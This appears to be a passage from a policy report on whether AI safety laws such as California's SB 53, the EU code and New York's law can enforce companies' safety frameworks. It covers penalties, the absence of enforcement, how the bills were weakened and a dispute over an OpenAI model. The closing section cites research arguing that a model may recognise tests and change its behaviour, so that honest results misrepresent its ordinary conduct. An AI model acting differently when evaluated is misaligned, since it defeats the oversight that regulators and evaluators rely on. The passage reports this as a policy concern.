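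Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company doesn't publish or update its framework, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025) gives the law's start date.

The EU has the largest penalty but requires less public disclosure than California does. This may explain how Mistral could sign the EU code and still have no published framework in 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether Mistral gave EU officials a framework privately or hasn't written one.

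California's law also allows penalties against a large developer that fails to follow its published framework, whereas the Seoul commitments left compliance to each company. But the developer still writes the framework, so it has a reason to avoid specific promises that a court could enforce. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains why.

A company can keep its most ambitious promises out of the document the law requires. Anthropic publishes a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The law had been in force for nearly eight weeks when Anthropic weakened its pause pledge, but it didn't require the company to keep that pledge.

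None of these measures requires API providers to leave a general content filter on. They deal with severe risks such as weapons and large-scale hacking, so a provider could comply and still sell unfiltered access to a toymaker. ZwillGen notes that states are also considering laws on companion chatbots and on mental health, which are closer to what families and schools worry about. But if those laws apply only to the company that runs the finished chatbot, API providers will have little new reason to change their defaults.

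### What the fines add, and what enforcement there has been

A $1 million penalty is small for a company the size of OpenAI or Google. In the earlier example, where the company loses $30 million if it is noticed dropping its safeguard, it keeps the safeguard only if the chance of being noticed is above 33%. Adding the penalty lowers that threshold to 32%, though a company that broke SB 53 repeatedly could face more than one penalty. The law may do more by raising the chance of being noticed, because it makes companies publish documents, report serious incidents and protect employees who speak up.

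By early December 2026, there was little enforcement to report. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, but no penalty under it appears to have been made public. The European Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for four months and doesn't appear to have fined any. New York's duties hadn't yet taken effect.

The threat of a penalty may still have led companies to comply, as the fuller frameworks that appeared before the deadlines suggest. Regulators may also be investigating privately. But a company deciding whether to take a legal duty seriously will look at what happened to others that broke it, and so far there are no examples.

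In February 2026, the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as "High" risk for hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required further safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying those safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work by itself for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

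Without SB 53, this dispute would only have been about whether OpenAI had kept its promise. Under the law, the attorney general can investigate and ask a court for a penalty. The dispute also shows that an ambiguous promise is hard to enforce even when the law requires a company to keep it. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify both a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Lawmakers could require the same of safety frameworks.

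The US government's most forceful intervention of 2026, the June order to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5, relied on export-control rules. Officials with a strong enough reason to act may therefore use an older law with broader powers. That can be faster, but developers can't easily prepare for rules that were not written with AI safety in mind.

### Can a law lock in a weak standard?

Companies can influence laws as well as promises. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the bill became weaker before it passed. Another California Legislature analysis lists changes that:

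- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually caused harm
- excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith
- kept risk assessments of models used only inside a company from the public, though the state gets a confidential summary
- stopped cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models

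The list doesn't identify who asked for each change. Some changes are plausibly justified, because a company that could be punished for an honest mistake might say less. Others, such as excluding contractors, are harder to defend on safety grounds. With the original $10 million penalty, the company in the example would have kept its safeguard if the chance of being noticed was above 25%, rather than above 32%.

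New York weakened its bill more. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is close to a legal version of the pause pledge, and set a maximum penalty of $30 million for repeat violations. The final law dropped the ban and cut that maximum to $3 million. Lawmakers were more willing to require companies to publish a framework than to prohibit a release.

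A weak law can do harm if it replaces something better, because companies may treat the legal minimum as all that anyone can reasonably expect. The law could then also provide the smoke screen that King and Lenox described. After an accident, a company could cite its published framework as proof that it had been careful. SB 53's limit on local rules also prevents California cities from trying something stricter.

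Supporters of these laws can reply that companies have even more control over voluntary promises and can't repeal SB 53. Even a weak law gives regulators information they can use to write a better one, and legislators can raise a penalty without starting again.

A law may also be out of date soon after it passes. SB 53 and the EU code partly avoid this by leaving many of the details to frameworks that companies revise, but this also lets companies weaken their standards. A legislature could set minimum requirements in law, such as an annual outside audit and a list of risks that every company must test for, and let a regulator update the tests.

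Disclosure may become less useful as models improve. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure works well when secrecy is the main obstacle, as with the simple statistical tools that some US courts use in sentencing. It works less well when a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. A company could then publish honest test results that misrepresent how its model would behave in ordinary use.

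Rost compared only six arrangements, was the only rater, and presents his conclusions as hypotheses. He considers voluntary commitments by AI companies the weakest of the six designs, but can't separate the effect of that weakness from the difficulty of overseeing very capable models. If he is right about disclosure, laws like SB 53 will also need regulators or evaluators who can run their own tests, including ones the model is unlikely to recognise.
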